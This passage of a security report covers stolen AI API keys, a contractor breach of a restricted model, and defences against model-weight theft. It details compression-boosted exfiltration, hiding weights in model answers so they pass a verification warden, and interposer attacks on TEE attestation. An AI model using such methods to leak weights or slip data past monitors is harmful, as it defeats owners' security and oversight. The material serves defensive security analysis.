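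Better identification could also reduce users' privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks how it would affect the people agents act for. An identity traceable to the user helps investigators after an incident, but it could also let every service the agent visits keep a record of that user's activities.

### Stolen and unprotected model access

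Stopping much of the abuse of model access doesn't require better designs than these, because the server has no login or the key is publicly exposed. The cloud security company Sysdig reports that the theft of model access, which it calls LLMjacking, had become a commercial business by early 2026. In a campaign known as Operation Bizarre Bazaar, attackers searched for open model servers and MCP servers using Shodan and Censys, two services that scan the internet and index the machines that respond. They looked for interfaces without a login, default network ports and exposed development servers, then tested what each one could do and resold the access.

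Pillar Security, a security company, documented the campaign with decoy servers. According to *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (mrdecentralize, 2026), the company recorded about 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days between December 2025 and January 2026, and found resellers offering access at discounts of 40 to 60 percent. The session count is good evidence that attackers constantly look for open servers, and it fits the 127,000 requests that Symantec's decoy received. But one automated scanner can produce thousands of sessions, and decoys can't show how many real servers are open. To count those, researchers would have to scan the internet for model servers and record which ones answer a harmless request, such as listing the available models, without requiring a key, though the count would include other people's decoys.

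Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys during several intrusions and used one for roughly three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One affiliate also worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards. The key gave the attackers computing they did not have to pay for, made their activity look like its owner's, and could be resold.

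Another group, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020, tricked an AI vendor's automated test environment into revealing its keys. The group's tools then switched automatically from the group's own keys to the stolen ones. Over about four days, the group tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in an unsuccessful attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says the keys in both cases came from customers' systems and the attackers never compromised Anthropic's own systems. It chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often keys are stolen or how long a typical theft lasts.

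Stolen keys can be hard to detect from a single request. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's key or account against that same customer, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is one reason it is moving towards 30-day data retention on its most capable models. Customers who chose to have Anthropic store nothing would have to give that up.

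### The contractors who reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic initially restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 40 companies because it was good at finding software flaws. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that the access path stayed open for several weeks, and that for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

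Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip in April, after its own monitoring had apparently raised no alarm for weeks. A stronger login would probably not have stopped these contractors, because the platform had a legitimate reason to admit them. The more important failure was in authorization, because a key obtained through a labelling platform should not have opened a restricted model. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that use for biological weapons is unlikely, and worries more that someone might have used the access for distillation.

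The press had reported a similar incident in April. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report that members of a private Discord chat gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. The date, the model and the involvement of a contractor match Anthropic's disclosure, but the disclosure does not mention a guessed location, so these may have been two separate incidents.

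### One leak under four designs

Suppose that a company's coding agent spends $30 a day on a model, and that a faulty program writes the agent's credential to a public log file. A thief copies it 20 minutes after the agent received it. Nobody withdraws the credential for three weeks, about as long as the ShinyHunters affiliates used their stolen key. The outcome depends on what was in the log:

| Credential in the log | How long it works | What it reaches | Whether the owner notices |
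|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API key | Three weeks | Everything the account may use | Perhaps, from the bill |
| API key limited to one model and $50 a day | Three weeks | One model, within the daily limit | Only if the limit stops the agent |
| One-hour token for one model | 40 minutes | One model | Probably not |
| One-hour token tied to a private key | Not at all | Nothing | Yes, if someone reviews rejected requests |

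With the limited key, a careful thief can spend $20 a day without stopping the agent, or $420 over the three weeks. A greedy thief reaches the limit on the first day, which reveals the theft. The one-hour token reduces the losses much further, but 40 minutes of extra use may be too little for anyone to notice. A new token appears in the log every hour, so a thief who can keep reading the log has access for the full three weeks.

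Even then, the thief can't use the token tied to a private key, because the log never contains the key. But this advantage disappears if the thief controls the agent's machine and can make requests from it. The thief can then use all four credentials for as long as the intrusion lasts, though the limits on models and spending still apply.

### Customers with harmful intentions

None of these designs stops misuse by a paying customer. The provider can ask for proof of identity, but criminals can get around this. The group GTG-50020 sent victims to copies of financial companies' verification pages, which relayed the real procedure. Once the victims had proved their identities, the group took over the verified sessions.

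Verifying a user's identity does not establish what the user intends to do. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. A request for help finding flaws in those companies' systems could have served either purpose, and the login would have been the same.

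## Preventing the theft of model weights

Weight theft means copying a model's weights without the owner's permission. This excludes distillation and leaks of know-how, which do not copy the weights, and open releases, which the owner permits. The line between weight theft and distillation is slightly blurred. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which researchers recovered a model's exact final layer only by querying it. But one layer is not a usable model, and a thief who wants all the weights has to gain access to a machine that holds them.

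### Protection at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption protects weights well while they are stored on a disk (at rest) or sent over a network (in transit). Someone who steals the disk or taps the cable cannot read the weights without the key, so the owner's main task is to guard the key.

Weights in use are harder to protect. The accelerator reads them from memory on every pass, and *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that encrypting this memory would slow each read far too much. Accelerators with confidential computing restrict who can read the memory but leave the weights in it unencrypted.

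A model is easier to steal when it is in service than when it is in training. During training, the weights change constantly and are kept in a few closely managed clusters. Once the model is finished, its weights are often held on rented machines in several places. They also stay the same across millions of requests, so a thief can copy them in pieces over several weeks and still assemble the full model.

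### Fewer people and programs with access

In early April 2026, Anthropic made hardening its own systems a company-wide priority, ahead of research where necessary. It had concluded that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown the existing controls. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Teams could return to their earlier work only after meeting strict criteria, which most had done by early summer.

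Anthropic reports that one result is fewer accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. An account with standing access can open such a system at any time without asking, and so can anyone who steals its credentials or bribes its holder. If the holder has to request access for a limited period, stolen credentials are useless most of the time, and every request leaves a record. The reduction covers automated accounts as well as human ones, which is sensible because an attacker can get in with a forgotten script's credentials as easily as with an engineer's login.

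Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a rule that a second employee must approve each request for access to the weights, so one stolen login or one dishonest employee should not be enough to obtain them. This safeguard depends on how carefully the approver checks each request. The company's cloud rules also block anyone from writing weights to storage outside its own perimeter. Sensitive operations fail if the request comes from an unapproved network, so a stolen token is useless on the thief's own computer.

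The February report also helps settle whether Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders" puts it below SL3. Anthropic defines them there as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This definition requires no training in espionage, so it includes ordinary engineers on the relevant teams. If the August risk report uses the term in the same sense, Anthropic's protection falls short of SL3. Cutting the number of accounts makes the group smaller but does not protect the company from those who remain. Anthropic has not published the size of the group.

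### Blocked traffic and approved software

An intruder who can read the weights still has to get them out. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, so a machine can connect only to destinations that a rule permits. Its internal services also have to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so a compromised machine can't get data from another service just by requesting it.

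The SL5 Standard, the draft for the highest security level, goes further and restricts what can run near the weights. Software must pass tests and carry a valid cryptographic signature to run there, so an intruder's copying tool would not start. The standard's *Security Architecture Overview* acknowledges that an attacker might still combine individually authorised operations to leak data, and that today's accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. One possible remedy is to fuse operations into larger units and verify that no unit or combination of units can leak data, although this would make the software more complicated to build.

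### Weight enclaves and egress limits

Control SC-7(21) of the SL5 Standard, *Isolation of System Components*, confines the most sensitive models to weight enclaves inside the company's isolated network. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's inner workings all happen inside an enclave because they need the weights. Everything else stays outside, including less risky models. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network link may connect it directly to another enclave. Staff must carry large transfers on encrypted physical media. For training across several sites, the standard gives the speculative example of couriers exchanging the sites' updates once a day.

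The enclave still has to send out results, so control SC-7(10), *Prevent Exfiltration*, adds a hardware device that caps the outgoing data rate. Malicious software inside the enclave can't raise the cap, so it holds even if nobody notices the theft.

With a cap on outbound data, the time needed to copy out a model's weights is their size divided by the permitted rate. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB, which would take about 11.6 days to copy out at 1 MB per second. If the thief first compresses the weights sixteenfold, the remaining 62.5 GB would take about 17 hours. Extending that to a year would require a cap of about 2 KB per second, or roughly 500 tokens of text per second.

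The speed of a theft depends on the total upload rate across all outlets. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each is allowed to send 1 MB per second, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish copying the uncompressed weights in 28 hours.

A company can work within a low cap if it reduces the data it needs to send across the boundary. The standard suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, sending out summaries instead of raw results, or moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. The most capable model could also write only the plan for an experiment and leave a weaker model outside the enclave to carry it out. This approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the output the company needs. Where they are not, the standard requires other controls. A public service that sends out 1 TB of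 text a day transmits as much data as the weights of a trillion-parameter model, so a hard cap suits a model for internal research much better than a popular product.

Since 2025, Anthropic has capped outgoing bandwidth, which it says is meant to make the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It has not published the cap, so outsiders can't calculate the minimum time needed to transfer its weights out.

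### How far a thief can compress a model

Companies routinely compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model still has to work quickly and well. A thief can accept damage to the stolen copy as long as it is repairable. Brown and colleagues exploited this by dividing each layer's weights into small groups and replacing every group with the closest entry in a shared list of patterns. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After unpacking the model, they trained it briefly to repair the damage.

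The best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Compressing it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then repairing it with further training, lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 56.5 to 54.9. A standard compression method scored 23.5 at the same size, which is no better than guessing. The repair used a billion tokens, equal to about 0.01 percent of the original training data. The same training applied to random weights left the score at chance, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. The repaired model was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, which the MMLU score does not reflect.

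The larger Qwen2-7B lost more, with its score falling from 70.5 to 61.2 at 2.26 bits per parameter and to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits. But it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models compress less well. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models compress better, because the weights of Llama-3-70B changed very little even at 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold compression. They did not fully test that model's abilities, however, so the upper end of their range, 100-fold, is still a conjecture.

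The sixteenfold figure is also slightly high, since going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is closer to a fourteenfold reduction. A model that already uses one byte per parameter shrinks only sevenfold at the same quality. At that ratio, the trillion-parameter model would take about 40 hours, rather than 17, to exfiltrate at 1 MB per second. This is still much less than the 11.6 days it would take without compression, so a company that sets an egress limit should base it on the compressed size.

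Brown and colleagues tested a defence against compression. They trained a small model to have less regular weights, but this made the weights only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. At best, that would lengthen a 40-hour transfer of stolen weights to 44 hours.

They also examined an earlier proposal to change the weights at intervals, so that pieces copied at different times no longer match. Two of the matrices in each attention layer affect the answers only through their product, so the owner can transform one and apply the inverse transformation to the other without changing what the model does. A thief can partly undo this by using the unchanged product to realign the pieces. In their experiment, one realigned layer worked again after a few dozen training steps, although restoring an entire model seemed much harder.

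One proposed defence is a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where that copy was in use. The watermark takes a tenth of a second to compute, and its full 128-bit message survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but the tests did not cover deliberate removal by a thief. A watermark doesn't stop a theft, and the owner can read it only if the stolen copy turns up. That might happen when a criminal sells the weights, but an intelligence service could run them in secret for years.

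### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls an inference server can hide the model's weights in the answers that a public service has to send to its users. This is steganography, which means hiding data inside something that looks innocent. For example, where two words would fit a sentence equally well, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. An accomplice with customer accounts collects the answers and reassembles the weights.

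Brown and colleagues modelled such a theft with figures roughly matched to GPT-4. They assumed 1.8 trillion parameters of two bytes each and a thief with 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of 100 million daily users. A tenth of the data sent to those accounts carries stolen weights, and the owner has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting the theft on any given day. The duration is the file size divided by the hidden data per day, and the thief succeeds if nobody notices before the end. Their formulas and inputs give the following durations and chances of success:

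| What users receive | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years, 0.2% | 188 days, 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days, 89% | 3.7 days, 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days, 99.4% | 4.4 hours, almost 100% |

These chances depend heavily on the assumed rate of detection. If it were 1 percent a day, the compressed text-only theft would succeed 15 percent of the time instead of 83. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by keeping the rate the same however much data the thief moves. Also, 32-fold compression is slightly stronger than any they tested on the small Qwen model, whose score fell to 48.4 at the strongest level tested. The difference between text and other media is more robust, since it follows from the size of the files. A developer can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the weights on servers that send out only text and producing images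 and sound elsewhere.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recomputing a sample of a model's answers to detect data hidden in them. It models the theft as a game in which an attacker inside the server receives a random string of *n* bits, representing the weights, and writes an answer that encodes it. A warden inspects the answer and can raise an alarm, in which case the attacker loses. Otherwise, an accomplice outside tries to recover the string and wins only if every bit is correct. A good checking rule rarely flags honest answers and gives the attackers almost no better chance than a blind guess, which has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of success.

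The warden can do its job because a model's choice of words is nearly repeatable. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one with the help of a random seed, a number that fixes all the later chance decisions. Anyone with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed should get the same token. The check proceeds in four steps:

1. The API server logs every prompt, answer and seed.
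2. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random and runs each one, with its prompt, through a trusted copy of the model. The text already exists, so a single pass gives the probabilities at every position. This is several times faster than writing the answer again.
3. At each position, the server estimates how likely an honest machine was to pick the recorded token with that seed.
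4. It flags tokens that were too unlikely, and security staff investigate significant discrepancies.

The estimate has to allow for some legitimate randomness. Accelerators round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can change with the number of requests in a batch. In the experiments, this left the next token undetermined at about 2 percent of positions.

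An attacker who wants to avoid an alarm can hide data only within this tolerance. If the warden would accept *k* different tokens at a position, the attacker's choice among them conveys at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. With two acceptable tokens at 2 percent of positions and one everywhere else, the limit averages 0.02 bits per token. Without a check, an attacker with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens could send 17 bits per token. The bound covers every possible code, so the defender doesn't have to guess which one the attacker will use.

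Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models, with 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, which has 30 billion parameters, an undetected attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the channel. For a 1 TB model and a service that sends out 1 TB a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the rate of false alarms as below 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. For every million honest tokens, staff would have to follow up fewer than 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

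The verification server needs to check only a random sample of answers. If 1 percent of all answers contain hidden weights, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one that does.

Compression weakens the result, because the game treats the weights as a random string that can't be compressed. Compressing to 1.15 bits per parameter, which worked on the small Qwen model, would cut the 200 days to about 14 if the 1 TB model uses two bytes per parameter, or 29 if it uses one. But the bound assumes an attacker who exploits every acceptable token perfectly, and real attackers would probably be slower. A delay of weeks would still give the owner's security staff much more time to notice the intrusion by other means.

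The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions about the rest of the system. The log must be complete and protected from tampering, because answers that bypass it are not checked. The attacker must not be able to take over the verification server or predict which answers it will sample. That server also holds a copy of the weights, but it can have a very tight egress limit because it needs to report little more than a verdict. The attacker must also have no control over the seeds. Otherwise, they could pass every check by trying seeds until a correctly generated answer happened to contain the bits they wanted to leak.

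The method does not cover side channels, such as data encoded in the timing of answers. Many services use a small model to draft tokens for the large one to accept. Some versions of this technique accept any token that is likely enough, which would give an attacker more choice of tokens. The check only detects hidden data, so to prevent a leak, the operator would have to hold back each answer until it had passed.

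### Reading the memory from outside

An egress limit cannot stop a thief who bypasses the network it controls. Developers often rent accelerators in other companies' data centres. There, a neighbouring customer's machine, another accelerator on the same high-speed links or a person with a probe inside the server may be able to read the memory directly. Jain and colleagues designed a program called CloakLM to make data read this way less useful to a thief.

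Such an outsider sees raw bytes, without the records that show which part of the model is where. This is normally a minor obstacle, because serving software stores weights in long unbroken stretches and in a predictable order. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across the accelerator's memory in 2 MB pages. The accelerator's address table still presents them to the serving software as continuous blocks, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills the link between the accelerator and its host computer with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

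In tests on two models, CloakLM reduced the share of the weights' address ranges with contiguous physical memory from over 90 percent to under 3 percent. Without CloakLM, the researchers reassembled 11 GB of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours. With it, they could not reassemble even 64 MB in the same time. CloakLM's extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Answers did not become measurably slower, but a model with 30 billion parameters took about 35 seconds longer to load.

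The scattered weights remain unencrypted, however. The reassembly attack tried different page orders until the model gave a known correct answer, which is infeasible with thousands of pages. A thief who could tell from the weights' values which pages belong together would not have to try every order, and the tests did not include such an attack. The evidence on eavesdropping is weaker still. Jain and colleagues lacked the special hardware, so they emulated the attack in software and targeted a small two-category classifier. CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 percent to 50 percent, the same as guessing.

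CloakLM does not protect models in training. It also fails against anyone who controls the host's operating system or firmware, because they can read the address table and put the pages back in order.

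## Confidential computing and attestation

Scattering weights across GPU memory does not protect them from someone who controls the host's operating system, which on a rented server is usually the cloud company. Confidential computing is meant for this situation. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or change, even with administrator rights. Intel's older SGX protects part of one program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The processor encrypts the protected memory, so the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, should be able to read only scrambled data.

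Customers cannot inspect remote hardware, so they also need evidence that a real TEE is running the software they expect. Attestation provides this evidence in a report that the hardware signs.

### A confidential session step by step

Suppose that a hospital wants to send patient notes to a medical model, and that the model's developer rents servers from a cloud company. A session could run as follows:

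1. As the confidential virtual machine starts, trusted firmware computes a hash of its initial code and configuration. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. This fingerprint is the measurement.
2. The developer's verification server sends a fresh random number. The processor puts the number and the measurement into a report and signs it with a private key that only genuine chips should hold. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
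3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, makes sure that the firmware is up to date, and compares the measurement with the expected one.
4. If everything matches, a key server sends the key for the encrypted weights through a channel that ends inside the TEE.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights. The hospital's software carries out its own check, then encrypts the notes so that only the TEE can read them. The answer returns the same way.

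The key server is needed because the processor's memory key is temporary. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that a large service constantly starts and stops machines, so any secret that has to outlast one machine must come from outside it.

A matching measurement shows which code started, but the code may still have flaws or keep copies of prompts. Someone has to examine the source and confirm that it produces the same measurement. The attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. Attested TLS adds attestation to an ordinary TLS connection, but an attacker can let the client verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden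 tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

### Three parties and five designs

A hospital that uses a developer's model on a cloud company's servers wants to hide its notes from both companies. The developer wants to hide the model's weights from the hospital and the cloud company, and the cloud company wants to be sure that code it cannot inspect will not harm its other customers. A single trusted execution environment (TEE) rarely satisfies all three. For instance, if the developer writes the code and the hospital never examines it, the TEE protects the notes from the cloud company, but the hospital has to trust the developer's assurance that the code does not expose them to the developer.

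NVIDIA's confidential GPUs are mainly a defence against the cloud provider. The first, the H100, shipped in 2023, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. It works with a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor, and they encrypt all data passing between them, but not the GPU's own memory. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a performance loss of less than 7 percent for typical language-model queries and almost none for large models and long inputs. Most of the overhead comes from moving data to the GPU, so it matters less when the GPU does more arithmetic per byte.

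Apple owns the models and the servers in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024, so users need protection from Apple itself. Apple records the measurements of its server software in a public log, and an iPhone encrypts a request only to servers whose measurements appear there. An outside company relays the requests, which hides the user's network address from Apple. Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own accelerators, and the user's device checks the servers by attestation before it sends anything. Both designs make it harder for staff to read prompts secretly. But Apple and Google design the chips that sign the attestation evidence, so users still have to trust them as hardware makers.

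In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published research on a design for confidential inference, intended to protect both model weights and prompts. The weights and prompts stay encrypted until they reach an environment that has passed attestation. Anthropic did not present the design as a finished service.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, propose Talaria, a system for customers who distrust the model's provider. Running a complete model inside each customer's virtual machine would need far too much memory, so Talaria divides the work. The provider's ordinary GPUs do the large multiplications that need the weights. A confidential virtual machine under the customer's control does everything else, including choosing the next token.

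A provider can reconstruct more than 97.5 percent of the tokens from the intermediate numbers that the GPUs normally receive, so Talaria adds a random mask to these numbers before sending them. If *E* is the true input, *M* the mask and *W* the weights, the GPU receives *E* + *M* and returns *EW* + *MW*. The virtual machine must then subtract *MW* without knowing *W*. To do this, it sends the GPU a fixed, non-secret matrix *P* in advance and stores the product *PW*. Every mask is a secret random combination *S* of the rows of *P*, so *M* = *SP*, and the virtual machine can compute *MW* as *S*(*PW*).

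A small example shows that the subtraction is exact. Let *E* be (3, 5), *P* be (1, 2) and *S* be 10, and let the rows of *W* be (2, 1) and (0, 4). The mask *SP* is (10, 20), so the GPU receives (13, 25) and returns (26, 113). The stored product *PW* is (2, 9). Multiplying it by *S* gives (20, 90), and subtracting that from the GPU's result leaves (6, 23), which equals *EW*.

In tests, the masks reduced token reconstruction to 1.34 percent on average without changing the model's output. But the published equations appear to leave a gap, because the provider knows *P* and any calculation that turns *P* into zero also cancels the mask. In the example, doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives 0 for *P* and 1 for both the masked and true inputs. *P* always has fewer rows than columns, so such calculations always exist. The 1.34 percent applies to existing attacks, and an attack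 that used this relation might reconstruct many more tokens.

The mathematics alone also does not protect the weights, because the virtual machine sees both *E* and *EW*, and with enough such pairs one could solve for *W*. Talaria prevents this by restricting the software in the virtual machine, and the provider verifies that software through attestation. If the TEE fails, the customer's prompts and the provider's weights can be exposed. Huang and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat model and assume that the provider follows the protocol.

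Homomorphic encryption would avoid the dependence on secure hardware because it lets a server compute directly on encrypted data without ever holding the key. Huang and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for large cloud models, and existing methods also need access to the model's parameters. Of the two approaches, only TEEs are currently practical for a busy service.

### Attacks through the memory bus

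An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a processor and a memory module, where it can observe or alter the traffic. Academic researchers used such boards in 2025 and 2026 to break TEEs from both Intel and AMD:

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Method | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects memory addresses | SGX and SEV-SNP |
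| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic | SGX attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP; NVIDIA GPU attestation |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP; TDX attestation |

WireTap works because SGX always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way. As Keysight (2025) describes, the researchers wrote known values to memory, recorded their encrypted forms and built a dictionary from them. They used it to recover the key that signs attestation reports. The extraction took less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

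An attacker with such a key can sign a report for any machine, including one without a TEE. In the hospital example, the signature would be valid, the measurement would match and the key server would send the attacker the key for the weights. If the verifier accepts any genuine chip, the attacker can use a signing key from a server they bought, without touching the developer's rented servers, but they still have to get the key server or the hospital to connect to the wrong machine.

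After the two attacks on DDR4 servers, *TEE.fail* showed that servers with DDR5, the memory in current cloud servers, are also vulnerable. The attack also worked against Ciphertext Hiding, a recent AMD feature designed to stop attackers from comparing encrypted values. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could break NVIDIA's GPU attestation without attacking the GPU, because NVIDIA's system relies on a confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor.

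TEE.fail could only observe memory traffic, and it had to slow down the memory. The interposer in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. It causes an error in a write command and suppresses the module's error signal, so the old contents stay in memory while the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The old data still decrypts correctly, and these TEEs do not check that it is current.

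On TDX, trusted firmware normally clears a new page table, which determines what memory a virtual machine can reach. DDRop discards those writes, so entries that the attacker prepared stay in the table and let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any physical address. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted a setting of a victim's virtual machine to switch on debug mode, which had a 50 percent chance of working per attempt. They then copied the victim's memory unencrypted. In another experiment, they replaced the measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one, and the hardware signed the false measurement. An optional TDX mode with stronger integrity checks prevents the first attack but not the second.

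AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope. The TEE.fail researchers suggested software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence at the time that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

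Before these studies appeared, the chipmakers had already said that their protections did not cover physical attacks. But that exclusion is hard to reconcile with the main selling point of confidential computing, protection from the cloud provider, because the provider's technicians have physical access to the hardware. Suppliers also have access before delivery, and De Meulemeester and colleagues mention authorities who could compel it. A hobbyist could afford all the equipment, so keeping attackers out depends on restricting physical access. A developer that wants to withstand disloyal staff at a data centre still needs cameras, locked racks and inspections of new hardware.

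Intel notes that platform owners can use their certificates to show which machines they control. An attestation verifier that accepts only those machines would reject a report signed with a key from an attacker's own server, but it would not detect an interposer inside an approved machine.

### Attacks in software

Physical security does not stop two 2026 attacks on SEV-SNP that need only privileged software. A TEE has to withstand attackers with those privileges, so the chipmaker cannot call the attacks out of scope.

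*Mior* (2026) interferes with the internal network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. A security processor normally sets up a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Mior redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the setup appears to succeed while the real table remains uninitialised. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data from a confidential virtual machine through traces in the processor's cache. It exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of attacks.

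Chipmakers can often correct such flaws with new firmware, and a verifier can then reject machines that run the old version. The physical attacks are harder to fix because they exploit the design of the memory encryption. Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX and to add post-quantum cryptography. Switching to TDX alone would not stop DDRop, which broke a fully updated TDX system.

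### Topics revealed by encrypted traffic

Even a perfect TEE has to send its answers over a network, and chat services usually stream them a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words, but an eavesdropper can still use the size and arrival time of each packet as side channels.

Microsoft's Whisper Leak study (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal what a conversation is about. The researchers sent 28 language models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions. They trained classifiers only on packet sizes and timing. For many models, the classifiers scored above 98 percent on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that were on the topic) with recall (the share of conversations on the topic that were flagged).

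A classifier that scores well on a balanced test may be of little use in practice, where the target topic is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of the others raises about 100 false alarms for every real case. The researchers therefore also estimated performance with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. For many models, they could set the threshold so that every alarm was correct and still find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations. An internet provider or government monitoring millions of people could use such a classifier, but it would have to choose the topics and train the classifier beforehand.

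OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text of varying length to their streamed responses, which disguises the size of each token. The study also examined sending tokens in groups and inserting fake packets. Each measure weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. A service could hide most of the pattern by sending the finished answer in one block of a standard size, but users would have to wait for the whole answer.

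### Reported weaknesses in encryption standards

Attestation and encrypted connections both depend on public-key cryptography, which uses paired public and private keys. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency cited discoveries by AI companies that affect some encryption now in use (NSA, 2026).

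Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public. Mehta, relaying the *Financial Times*, describes software "capable of breaking certain encryption standards", a stronger claim than the companies made. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that officials have not said which algorithms are affected either.

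Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Elliptic curves are the basis of much public-key cryptography. The NSA tells organisations to look for curves other than P-384 and P-521, which include P-256 and Curve25519, the curves that secure most web connections. It still accepts P-384 and RSA, an older method, as temporary replacements.

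Other evidence fits this reading. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256 was broken. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) says that on 7 December the *New York Times* also reported a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography. The status of RSA is less clear, but Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing, advised people in a post to assume that it is affected too (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Nobody has published what resources an attack would require. Valsorda thinks the official wording may mean that an attack is barely practical so far.

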